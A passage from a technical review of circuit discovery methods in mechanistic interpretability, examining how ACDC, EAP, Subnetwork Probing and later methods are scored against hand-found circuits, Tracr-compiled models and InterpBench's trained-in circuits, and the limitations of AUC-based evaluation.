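Finally, a template can supply as many prompts as needed, which makes averages stable but does not ensure broad coverage. The 297,000 combinations of names in IOI fill only 15 sentence frames, and greater-than has one frame with 120 nouns. Hanna, Liu and Variengien warn that the choice of dataset effectively sets the scope of the phenomenon under study. Their circuit also operates on some prompts that call for a smaller year, where it produces the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that repeating both names makes GPT-2 small much less reliable. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the three-step IOI algorithm produces no answer on such prompts.

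## Scoring methods by how well they recover hand-found circuits

With the three hand-found circuits written out as lists of edges, Conmy and colleagues could grade an algorithm by comparing its edges with a list. They count each edge in the model as a yes-or-no decision and describe the result by two rates, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{reference edges returned}}{\text{all reference edges}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{other edges returned}}{\text{all other edges}}$$

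A high TPR means the method found the reference circuit, and a low FPR means it left out most of the rest of the model.

Each method has a setting that controls how large a circuit it returns: the threshold $\tau$ in ACDC, the penalty $\lambda$ in Subnetwork Probing and the number of components $k$ in HISP. Sweeping this setting from strict to lenient gives a series of circuits. Plotting their TPR against their FPR gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. For a method that ranks all edges, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge.

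ACDC returns one circuit per threshold rather than a ranking, so its ROC curve has gaps. Conmy and colleagues fill them pessimistically by keeping the curve at the lower TPR between two measured points until it reaches the next point's FPR.

### ACDC's results on the three tasks

Conmy and colleagues ran each method with two metrics and two kinds of ablation. The edge-level AUCs were as follows, where "task metric" means logit difference for IOI and docstrings and probability difference for greater-than:

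| Ablation and metric | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample, KL divergence | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Resample, task metric | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Zero, KL divergence | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
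| | Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Zero, task metric | IOI | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| | Greater-than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| | Docstring | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |

With resample ablation and KL divergence, ACDC comes first on every task, averaging 0.90 against 0.86 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.76 for HISP. When the task metric replaces KL divergence, ACDC comes last, averaging 0.67 against 0.82 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.79 for HISP. With zero ablation and KL divergence, Subnetwork Probing does worse than chance on all three tasks. On two small compiled models, however, ACDC recovers the circuit perfectly only with zero ablation. The claim that ACDC is the best of the three methods holds for one combination of metric and ablation. A researcher studying a new task would have to choose that combination without a reference circuit to check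 it against.

HISP looks much steadier, but in five of the six comparisons its scores under the two ablations are identical to three decimal places. This is surprising because the formula for its importance score contains the corrupted activation.

The best-known result from this work is on the greater-than task, where ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges touch all five types of component in the hand-found circuit. However, ACDC recovered at most 26% of the 262 reference edges. The run used probability difference as its metric, and with that metric ACDC's AUC on greater-than is only 0.461.

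The pessimistic way of drawing the curve probably explains part of this contrast. If a method produced only this one circuit before jumping to the full model, its curve would stay flat at 0.26, giving an AUC of 0.26. Joining the same two points with a straight line would give 0.63. An AUC below 0.5 in the table can therefore mean either that a method tends to select the wrong edges or that the sweep found few useful circuits between a very small one and a very large one.

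On IOI, one ACDC run with KL divergence returned nine attention heads. All nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, and they are enough to do the task. They do not include the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the metric, ACDC missed these heads at every threshold, because removing a harmful head raises the logit difference and ACDC therefore leaves it out. KL divergence measures changes in either direction, but even then the negative heads appeared only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges and included heads that are not mentioned in the IOI study, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

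The scoring rule counts those extra heads as errors, though some of them may contribute to the task. The docstring task provides a clearer example. ACDC's circuit included head 1.0, which was not among the eight heads in the original hand-found circuit, but which Heimersheim and Janiak had later added because it improved performance. An edge through this head counts as a false positive even if ACDC was right to include it.

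The docstring runs also show that a circuit can closely match the reference yet perform the task worse than a circuit with many false positives. At a threshold of 0.095, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely match the 37 in the reference circuit. This circuit's average logit difference is −1.7, so it usually gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. At 0.005, ACDC returned 258 edges with a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's 0.48. At least 221 of these edges are false positives by the reference, in a model with only 1,377 edges.

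### How a high AUC can flatter a method

The FPR is the share of edges outside the reference circuit that a method wrongly includes. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,041 belong to the IOI reference circuit and 31,450 do not, so even an FPR of 1% means about 315 wrong edges. If the method has found half of the reference circuit by then, it returns about 520 right edges, and 38% of its circuit is wrong. On greater-than, an FPR of 1% means about 322 wrong edges, more than the 262 in the whole reference circuit.

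The share of returned edges that are right is called precision. With $P$ reference edges and $N$ others, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot P}{\text{TPR}\cdot P + \text{FPR}\cdot N}$$

Since $N$ is 30 times $P$ on IOI and 123 times $P$ on greater-than, a method with a small FPR can still return more wrong edges than right ones. Suppose a method's ROC curve rises in a straight line to a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%, then in another straight line to the top right corner. Its AUC is 0.875, about what ACDC scored on IOI, but the circuit at the bend has around 830 right edges and 1,570 wrong ones, a precision of 35%. A person trying to work out the algorithm from that circuit would spend most of their time on edges that aren't in the reference circuit.

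The AUC also gives most of its weight to circuits too large to be useful. On IOI, a circuit with an FPR above 3.3% has more wrong edges than the reference circuit has edges, so about 97% of the horizontal axis describes circuits larger than the one the method is supposed to find. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Conmy and colleagues knew that these runs supplied most of the points on their curves, although they did not expect circuits of that size to matter much for discovery.

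Plotting precision against recall (the same as the TPR) avoids the problem, because precision falls as soon as wrong edges outnumber right ones. Hanna and colleagues did this for the top 200 edges of EAP and EAP-IG. On greater-than, EAP-IG had better precision and recall. On IOI, the two methods were about equal for edges. They left the MLPs out of the IOI comparison because the role of the MLPs in the hand-found circuit is unclear. Most later work still uses the AUC.

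### Later methods on the same tasks

In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor. They attribute the method's influence to its framing, the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test the algorithms against known circuits. Many later papers replaced the algorithm but kept the test, which supports this explanation.

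Syed and colleagues made the first of these comparisons. In their ROC curves, EAP has the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence does on the third. EAP uses a small fraction of the compute that ACDC needs. They also ran ACDC on only the edges that EAP kept, and on the docstring task this recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone.

Surprisingly, EAP beats ACDC even though it only approximates the patching that ACDC performs directly, and its scores match the true patching effects poorly. However, ranking edges does not require accurate effect sizes, and EAP has one advantage over ACDC with a task metric, which is that it ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores. Ablating edges from the negative heads improves the logit difference, so these edges get large positive scores and rank high.

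EAP recovers the early parts of the IOI circuit less well than the later parts. Syed and colleagues grouped its scores by the type of head each edge comes from. The scores were clearly different from zero for the Name Movers and the negative heads, which write directly to the output, but were centred around zero for the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads. These four types detect the repeated name and pass the information on, which is most of the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described. A single AUC does not distinguish a method that recovers this part of the circuit from one that mainly finds the heads near the output.

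Two methods from 2024 drop edges and score attention heads alone. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split the output of a head $s$ into two parts. The relevant part $\beta_s$ is its deviation from the head's average output on reference prompts, and the irrelevant part $\gamma_s$ is that average. They then carry both parts forward through the model's equations to a set of target components $T$ and score the head by

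$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

which measures how large the relevant part is when it arrives. The search starts with the model's output as the target, takes the heads with the highest scores, and makes those the next targets. Because the score ignores sign, the method picks up harmful heads as easily as helpful ones.

Hsu and colleagues report that their method averages an AUC of 97% over the three tasks and runs in seconds, while ACDC takes hours. EAP was about as fast as their method but recovered slightly less of the IOI and greater-than circuits. Hsu and colleagues describe the three tasks as standard for benchmarking, and the hand-found circuits as an "imperfect reference standard" that people use because they lack a true one.

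O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, do without interventions altogether. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes its input using a few active features at a time, on the outputs of all the heads for ten prompts. Some of the prompts elicit the behaviour and others are corrupted versions. Each head's output on a prompt then gets an integer code, the number of its most active feature. The score of head $i$ is

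$$u_i = \frac{|p_i \setminus n_i|}{|p_i \cup n_i|}$$

where $p_i$ is the set of codes it shows on the clean prompts and $n_i$ the set on the corrupted ones. A head scores high if it often enters states on clean prompts that it never enters on corrupted ones.

O'Neill and Bui's method had a higher AUC than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP in every comparison except the edge-level docstring test, where ACDC won. It also found both negative heads on IOI. Its margin over ACDC is partly due to O'Neill and Bui averaging each older method's AUC over KL divergence and the task metric. On greater-than, with resample ablation at the edge level, ACDC scores 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the task metric, which average to 0.66. A user who followed the advice of Conmy and colleagues and chose KL divergence would get the 0.853.

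The circuits are less selective than one would expect from their AUCs. O'Neill and Bui choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, against the reference. Even so, their IOI circuit has 40 heads, compared with 26 in the reference, and their greater-than circuit has 29, compared with nine. At most 65% of the heads in the first circuit and 31% in the second can therefore match the reference. Both circuits perform almost exactly as well as the full model.

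They also chose the corrupted prompts by recovery score. For greater-than they tried five kinds, and the best were impossible sentences in which the war ends in an earlier century than it began, which did better than the "01" prompts from the original study. This way of choosing prompts would not work on a new task, because it requires a reference circuit.

As a sanity check, O'Neill and Bui ranked heads by the size of the difference between their average outputs on clean and corrupted prompts. With around 500 prompts, this reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, though on docstrings adding prompts made it worse. The ranking involves no ablation or search, and it cannot show that a head affects the output. In the component-level tables of Conmy and colleagues, Subnetwork Probing scores 0.842 on IOI and 0.827 on greater-than with KL divergence, and ACDC scores 0.880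 and 0.890. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from somewhat different lists of components, but an AUC in the low 0.8s on these tasks is weak evidence that a method has identified causes.

Researchers still use hand-found circuits to test new methods. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) mix random noise into each component's output and train the mixing weights to add as much noise as possible without changing the model's predictions. The components that must stay free of noise form the circuit, and the method doesn't need corrupted prompts. They first test whether it reproduces the IOI and greater-than circuits from earlier work.

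*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ACDC by storing most of the model in 8-bit numbers and keeping full precision only for the component under test. It uses the AUC on the three tasks to check that the faster version still works. Errors in the reference circuits matter less here because the aim is to test whether the two versions of ACDC agree. Comparing their edge lists directly would test this better.

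AUCs from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same algorithm, model and task. For ordinary ACDC on IOI, Wang, Yang and colleagues report baseline AUCs of 0.98 with KL divergence and 0.97 with the task metric, while Conmy and colleagues reported 0.869 and 0.589. The KL divergence gap is more than twice ACDC's lead over Subnetwork Probing in the original comparison, and the task metric gap is larger than any difference between methods on IOI with resample ablation.

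### What an uncertain reference does to the scores

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their reference circuits limit what anyone can conclude from the scores. Syed and colleagues repeat the point and add that the test cannot be used on behaviours that people do not yet understand, where an automated method would be most useful.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the reference edges do nothing, and that a perfect method ranks every real edge first and places the idle ones at random among the rest. Its AUC is then

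$$(1 - r)\cdot 1 + r \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{r}{2}$$

If 26% of the edges were idle, a perfect method would score 0.87, which is what ACDC scored on IOI. That much padding is not far-fetched for IOI, where the list links whole classes of heads to each other. A method that scores 0.87 might be mediocre, or it might be better than the reference. (The 0.98 of Wang, Yang and colleagues, if they used the same list, would leave little room for idle edges.)

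Papers disagree about which attention heads belong to the hand-found circuits. For greater-than, O'Neill and Bui count nine heads and Hsu and colleagues list eight. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues list head 11.0 where Wang and colleagues list the negative head 11.10. This is presumably a misprint, since Hsu and colleagues report finding 11.10. If their code has the same error, they counted 11.10 as a mistake when their method had correctly found it.

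The reference circuits for the docstring task differ on heads 0.2 and 0.4. Hsu and colleagues include them, as Heimersheim and Janiak did, while Conmy and colleagues leave them out. O'Neill and Bui's autoencoder method selects neither head, and they take its agreement with ACDC here as a promising sign of reliability. But both methods look for differences between clean and corrupted prompts, and these heads carry the same information in both kinds of prompt, so neither method should be expected to find them. The methods agree here because they share this limitation, and scoring them against a reference circuit that also omits the heads counts the omission as correct.

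Some recent work omits this warning. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the hand-found IOI circuit a reliable reference and reports the percentage of its nodes that each method recovers in circuits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes. Its own method recovers more than most of the others, which the paper treats as a reason to trust the method's circuits on tasks that have no reference. The percentage measures recall at a fixed circuit size and does not show whether the other nodes a method selects do anything.

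### Overlap without faithfulness

Even if the reference circuit is correct, a method can recover nearly all of it and still return a circuit that doesn't work. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than a model with every edge corrupted. The corresponding circuit for greater-than was 51% faithful.

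These figures count nodes, and a node counts as recovered if the circuit contains any working connection through it. A circuit can therefore include almost all the right heads but lack the edges that carry the signal between them. Counting edges is stricter, but a circuit can still score well without an important edge because all edges count equally. On IOI, losing an edge that feeds everything downstream lowers the TPR by a thousandth and can destroy the behaviour.

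Hanna and colleagues saw a similar pattern on subject–verb agreement, where they had no hand-found circuit and used one from exact patching as the reference. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with this reference more than EAP-IG's did, but EAP's circuit was largely unfaithful, while EAP-IG's worked well.

Despite these results, hand-found circuits may still be a good target. Hsu and colleagues found them more faithful than circuits of equal size from either their own method or EAP, so the people who built them had evidently picked out components that matter. But a circuit that partly matches a hand-found one does not achieve a proportional share of its performance. *PAHQ* is one of the papers that blur the distinction between matching a reference circuit and being faithful. In it, Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the AUC as a way to assess faithfulness, although computing it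 never requires running the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues themselves give a good argument for overlap, which is that faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete. Many different circuits can reproduce the model's behaviour equally well, and some of them leave out components that the model uses, including those that work against the right answer. If the hand-found circuit is complete, overlap with it can reveal these omissions where faithfulness cannot. On IOI, for example, a measure of task performance gives no reason to include the negative heads, but comparison with the hand-found circuit shows that they are missing.

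The strength of this reply depends on the reference circuit being complete, and there is direct evidence that the IOI circuit is not. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model very differently, and they could not say what was missing. The AUC also drops little when a method misses the negative heads, because they are only two of the circuit's 26 heads. A method that ranked all the other heads perfectly and placed these two at random would still have a head-level AUC of 0.96.

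Hanna and colleagues conclude that a completeness measure should ideally work without a reference circuit, as faithfulness does. For comparing two circuits, they suggest a distance that weights each edge by its importance. This would require researchers to publish a score for every edge in their circuits, not just a list of the edges.

Newer papers use the IOI task in different ways. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) keeps the prompts and scores its circuits with two metrics introduced by Mueller and colleagues, both of which are areas computed from the faithfulness curve. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that implements six discovery algorithms, reports patching and ablation scores and also checks which of the known IOI heads each algorithm ranks highly. The stated purpose of this check is to confirm that the code finds the right components and "not merely a high-scoring subgraph".

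## Compiled models and planted circuits as known answers

When a circuit discovery method disagrees with a circuit found by hand, either may be wrong. Researchers can reduce this doubt by building a model whose algorithm they know in advance. They can compile a program into a transformer's weights, or train a network so that chosen components have to carry out a given algorithm.

### From a program to weights

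*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021. Each RASP operation matches something a transformer layer can do. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, like an MLP. A select operation marks which positions each position should read from, and an aggregate operation averages a value over the marked positions. Together, they correspond to an attention head.

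The main example, which later papers call x-proportion, computes what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions, so the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

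Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take, given a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length.
3. It translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select–aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
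5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Tracr builds an MLP as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categories, and as a piecewise linear approximation if they are numbers. It multiplies each head's attention scores by 100 before the softmax turns them into attention weights, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the marked positions and gives almost none to the rest.

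The compiled x-proportion model has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve dimensions hold the input tokens, their positions and a constant. The MLP in the first layer writes `is_x` into another dimension, and the attention head in the second layer writes the result into the last one. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing, and exist only because each transformer layer has both components.

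This tidy layout makes compiled models easy to understand but limits their value as a test. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Tracr also reserves separate dimensions for every variable throughout the network, whereas trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap (superposition). RASP cannot express the probabilistic behavior of language models, whose components often just raise or lower the probability of some tokens. A discovery method might do well on compiled models by exploiting these peculiarities, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as a minimum bar.

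They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-proportion model still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single number. The compressed model no longer followed the program exactly, so the program was not a reliable answer key for it.

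### One program, two answer keys

Miller and colleagues show with the x-proportion model that researchers can know the program without knowing exactly which edges belong to the circuit.

The model has four working parts: the input, the first MLP, the attention head in the second layer and the output. Conmy and colleagues had used it to test ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, and their ground-truth circuit included a direct edge from the input to the attention head. The head gets `is_x` from the MLP and uses the input edge only for position, which tells it the order of the tokens.

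The position signal does not depend on which tokens are in the prompt, so it is the same for the clean prompt y, x, z, x, w and the corrupted prompt z, w, w, y, x. Resample ablation therefore replaces the signal with an identical one, and the output does not change. Zero ablation erases the signal, which makes all the head's attention scores equal. The head then averages over the whole sequence and gives the same fraction at every position. The edge that carries the position signal is thus necessary only under zero ablation.

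The answer key of Conmy and colleagues was correct for zero ablation, but the three methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and all three failed to recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues then scored the methods against the edges that matter under resample ablation, using versions of Subnetwork Probing and HISP that work on single edges. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both on x-proportion and on a second compiled model that reverses its input. The mismatch also explains why ACDC scored perfectly on these models in the original study only with zero ablation.

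A mismatch over a single edge can lower a method's score. At the level of whole heads, the x-proportion program needs four edges if position counts and three if it doesn't. A method that ranks three of the four edges perfectly and places the position edge at random would have an AUC of about 0.875. On a task with a less certain reference, a reader would probably blame the method for the lower score.

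Even in the x-proportion model, where every weight is known, the right circuit depends on the choice of ablation. The shorter answer key is complete for a researcher who only wants to know how the model turns different tokens into different fractions. One could still argue that the first key is correct, since the head does use position, and that methods based on resample ablation should score below 1 for missing it. The same choice came up with heads 0.2 and 0.4 in the docstring circuit, but there an imperfect hand analysis could also have explained the disagreement.

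The perfect scores are also less impressive because four parts allow only six forward edges, or a few more if the head's query, key and value count separately. A method that failed here when scored against the correct circuit would have a serious problem, but success is only weak evidence that it can find a circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Training a circuit into a network

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known algorithm but learns the weights by gradient descent. It builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

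IIT uses a high-level model $M^H$, here a transformer compiled by Tracr, and a low-level model $M^L$, the network to train. A map $\Pi$ assigns each variable $V^H$ of the high-level model to components of the low-level one. Let $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when $V$ takes the value it has on a source input $s$. This is the same operation as resample ablation. The interchange loss is

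$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

The loss is low if a swap in the trained network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the program. In x-proportion, suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, x, x, a. Swapping `is_x` replaces its values on the base with its values on the source, so the program takes the running average of 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The trained network has to give the same output when its first MLP's output on the base is replaced with that MLP's output on the source.

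IIT's weakness is that it never intervenes on components outside the map. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose this node computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The two extra terms cancel, so the output is always correct. Replacing the first node's value with its value on another input $s$ gives $3s + 2$, which is also correct. But if $x = 1$, replacing only the second node's value with its value for $s = 4$ changes the output from 5 to 8. A component supposedly outside the circuit affects the answer, and IIT does not penalize this.

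Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a strictness loss for each component $V^L$ outside the map:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. The network now has to give the right answer even when an outside component takes its value from another input. A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the output of the network without any intervention to $y_b$, so that it still learns the task itself.

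In networks trained with IIT, Gupta and colleagues found many components outside the circuit that changed the answer when resampled. In the 16 main networks trained with SIIT, resampling such a component changed at most 9% of answers, in the x-proportion network, and no more than 1% in most of the others.

However, the strictness loss does not stop an outside component from adding the same amount on every input, because replacing its output with its output on another input changes nothing. Zero ablation reveals such components. In a network that subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones, zeroing the median outside component changes 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, although they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues' argument suggests a simpler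 reading, which is that training planted these circuits with respect to resample ablation, so they are correct answers only for methods that use a similar ablation.

Mean-ablating all the components outside the circuit at once, the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, gives a more worrying result. The x-proportion network's accuracy falls to zero when an answer counts as correct only if it moves by less than 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy is 84%, but that tolerance is generous for an output between 0 and 1. Among the 14 networks that output categories, the median accuracy is about 90%, and the lowest is 63%, in a network that only has to copy its input.

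A method could recover the planted x-proportion circuit exactly and get a perfect recovery score, even though that circuit fails a common test of faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. The training method may also be partly responsible for the failure, because it intervened on one component outside the circuit at a time, so two of them could still compensate for each other. To discourage this in the 69 networks they added later, they resampled a random half of the outside components together, but the published comparison of methods uses the first 16 networks.

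### What InterpBench contains

The benchmark consists of 86 models. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them on programs compiled by Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench. The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues matched each compiled head to a random head in the same layer of the trained network, which leaves other heads outside the circuit. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam by keywords and classifying tokens by the emojis in them.

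The remaining model performs indirect object identification with a simplified, three-step form of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. A duplicate-token component outputs the position of a name's earlier occurrence, or −1 if there is none. An S-inhibition component passes this on from the previous position, and a name mover raises the logits of all the names that have not been inhibited. The simplified circuit leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and the second route through induction heads. The network has six layers with four heads each, and each step of the circuit maps to a whole layer, so even a perfect result would not show that a method can pick out individual heads.

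Most of the other circuits are even smaller. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the components of 84 InterpBench circuits and counted 163, an average of fewer than two per circuit. Many of the programs need only a single MLP because they just apply a function to each number separately, such as cubing it, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime.

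The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of the 84 models had the same circuit as one of eight others. Removing these and one defective model leaves 35 distinct circuits. When they tried to extend the benchmark by applying SIIT to 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile, so they could use only eight. Researchers evidently have to check a planted circuit before relying on it as a known answer.

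### How realistic the planted models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, small transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For x-proportion, they measured how far each network's weight distribution was from the natural network's. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

InterpBench also tested whether SIIT-trained and compiled networks respond to circuit discovery as naturally trained ones do. It ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated everything ACDC rejected and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the natural networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. ACDC usually recovered the circuit in a compiled model at least as well as in its SIIT counterpart, which suggests that training makes the circuit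 somewhat harder to recover.

Networks trained with plain IIT came slightly closer to the natural ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion. If the pattern is real, the constraint that keeps other components from interfering also makes networks less like natural ones, because ordinary training does not impose it.

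These checks show that the planted models resemble other tiny networks trained on a single task. They do not show a resemblance to language models, and one of Gupta and colleagues' own measurements suggests a large difference. In their planted model for indirect objects, resampling a typical component of the circuit changes the answer 99% of the time, and resampling an outside component almost never does. In GPT-2 small, resampling a component of the hand-found circuit changes the answer 2.8% of the time on average, and for other components the figure is 0.9%. (Both averages leave out the first MLP, which has an effect of 99.9% and which Wang and colleagues did not study.)

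Gupta and colleagues use the GPT-2 result to argue for planted circuits, because some components outside the hand-found circuit have larger effects than some inside it. But the mechanism in GPT-2 is also much more spread out and redundant than the one in the planted model, where the relevant components are very easy to tell apart from the rest. A discovery method has to handle this redundancy and spread whether or not the reference circuit is accurate.

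### How the methods compare

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models and compared their edge-level AUCs. ACDC did significantly better than both versions of Subnetwork Probing and far better than plain EAP, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. Tan and colleagues later reran the same methods on 16 models chosen to avoid duplicates, 15 from InterpBench and one of their own. The table shows both sets of results. The effect size in the middle column is the probability that a randomly chosen AUC from ACDC is higher than one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

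| Method | Probability that ACDC scores higher (Gupta and colleagues) | Median AUC in the rerun (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.742 | 0.848 |

In the first study, ACDC had a small but statistically significant advantage over the edge version of Subnetwork Probing (p = 0.028). The reported p-values fit a test that compares the methods model by model, where a small lead can be significant if it is consistent across models. ACDC's lead over the original version, which masks whole components, was larger, as expected when the score counts edges.

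The result for plain EAP is the most surprising, since it had mostly outperformed ACDC on the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the planted models, which they suspect came from training the networks until they passed every intervention test on the validation data. When a network already assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer, its loss is nearly flat at the clean prompt, so EAP underestimates the importance of edges and EAP-IG should do better.

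This explanation fits the two versions of EAP well but Subnetwork Probing less well, although Gupta and colleagues offer it for that method too. Both versions of Subnetwork Probing depend on gradients, yet the edge version did about as well as EAP-IG.

Plain EAP is no longer weak in the rerun, with a median AUC of 0.960, close to ACDC's and well above both versions of Subnetwork Probing. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of models and chose between raw and absolute scores for each method by testing on separate models. Either change might explain the improvement, but they did not investigate it. The earlier result may therefore depend on details of the set-up as well as on the gradients.

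The ranking of the methods also depends on how one draws the ROC curve. The medians in the table use every threshold that each method provides. Tan and colleagues' main analysis uses the same models and planted circuits but draws each curve through circuits of ten fixed sizes. In that analysis, EAP-IG has the highest median and ACDC's is slightly below 0.946.

As with the hand-found circuits, a method can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes. In the median model of the rerun, the planted circuit makes up 5.7% of the edges. Tan and colleagues limited each method to a circuit no larger than the planted one and measured precision and recall. ACDC had the best median precision, 0.708, and a recall of 0.562. EAP-IG had 0.583 for both. So ACDC, with a median AUC of 0.979, typically finds a little over half of a small planted circuit, and almost 30% of the edges it returns are wrong.

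These errors are more informative than errors on a hand-found circuit, where an unlisted head may well contribute to the task. Training a planted model specifically suppresses the influence of components outside the circuit, and researchers can check this by intervening on those components. An extra component in a method's output is therefore much more likely to be a real mistake.

SIIT still leaves some doubt about the correct circuit, because it constrains whole attention heads but not how a head divides its work among query, key and value. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the three before scoring, so a method that picks the wrong input of the right head gets full credit. The planted circuit can also include unnecessary components. In the network that copies its input, replacing at least one component's value with its value from another input has no measurable effect on the answer.

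### What failure on a planted circuit predicts

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small, that each performs only one task and that results may not carry over to the models people want to understand. They still describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in these small models will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

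This follows only if everything that makes the planted models difficult is also present in language models. That is a reasonable assumption about size. The median graph in the rerun's models has 262 edges and the largest has 1,520, and a method that can't handle graphs of this size is unlikely to handle the millions of edges in a large model. The assumption is also reasonable for the number of tasks, since a method that can't isolate the only algorithm in a network will probably not find one among thousands.

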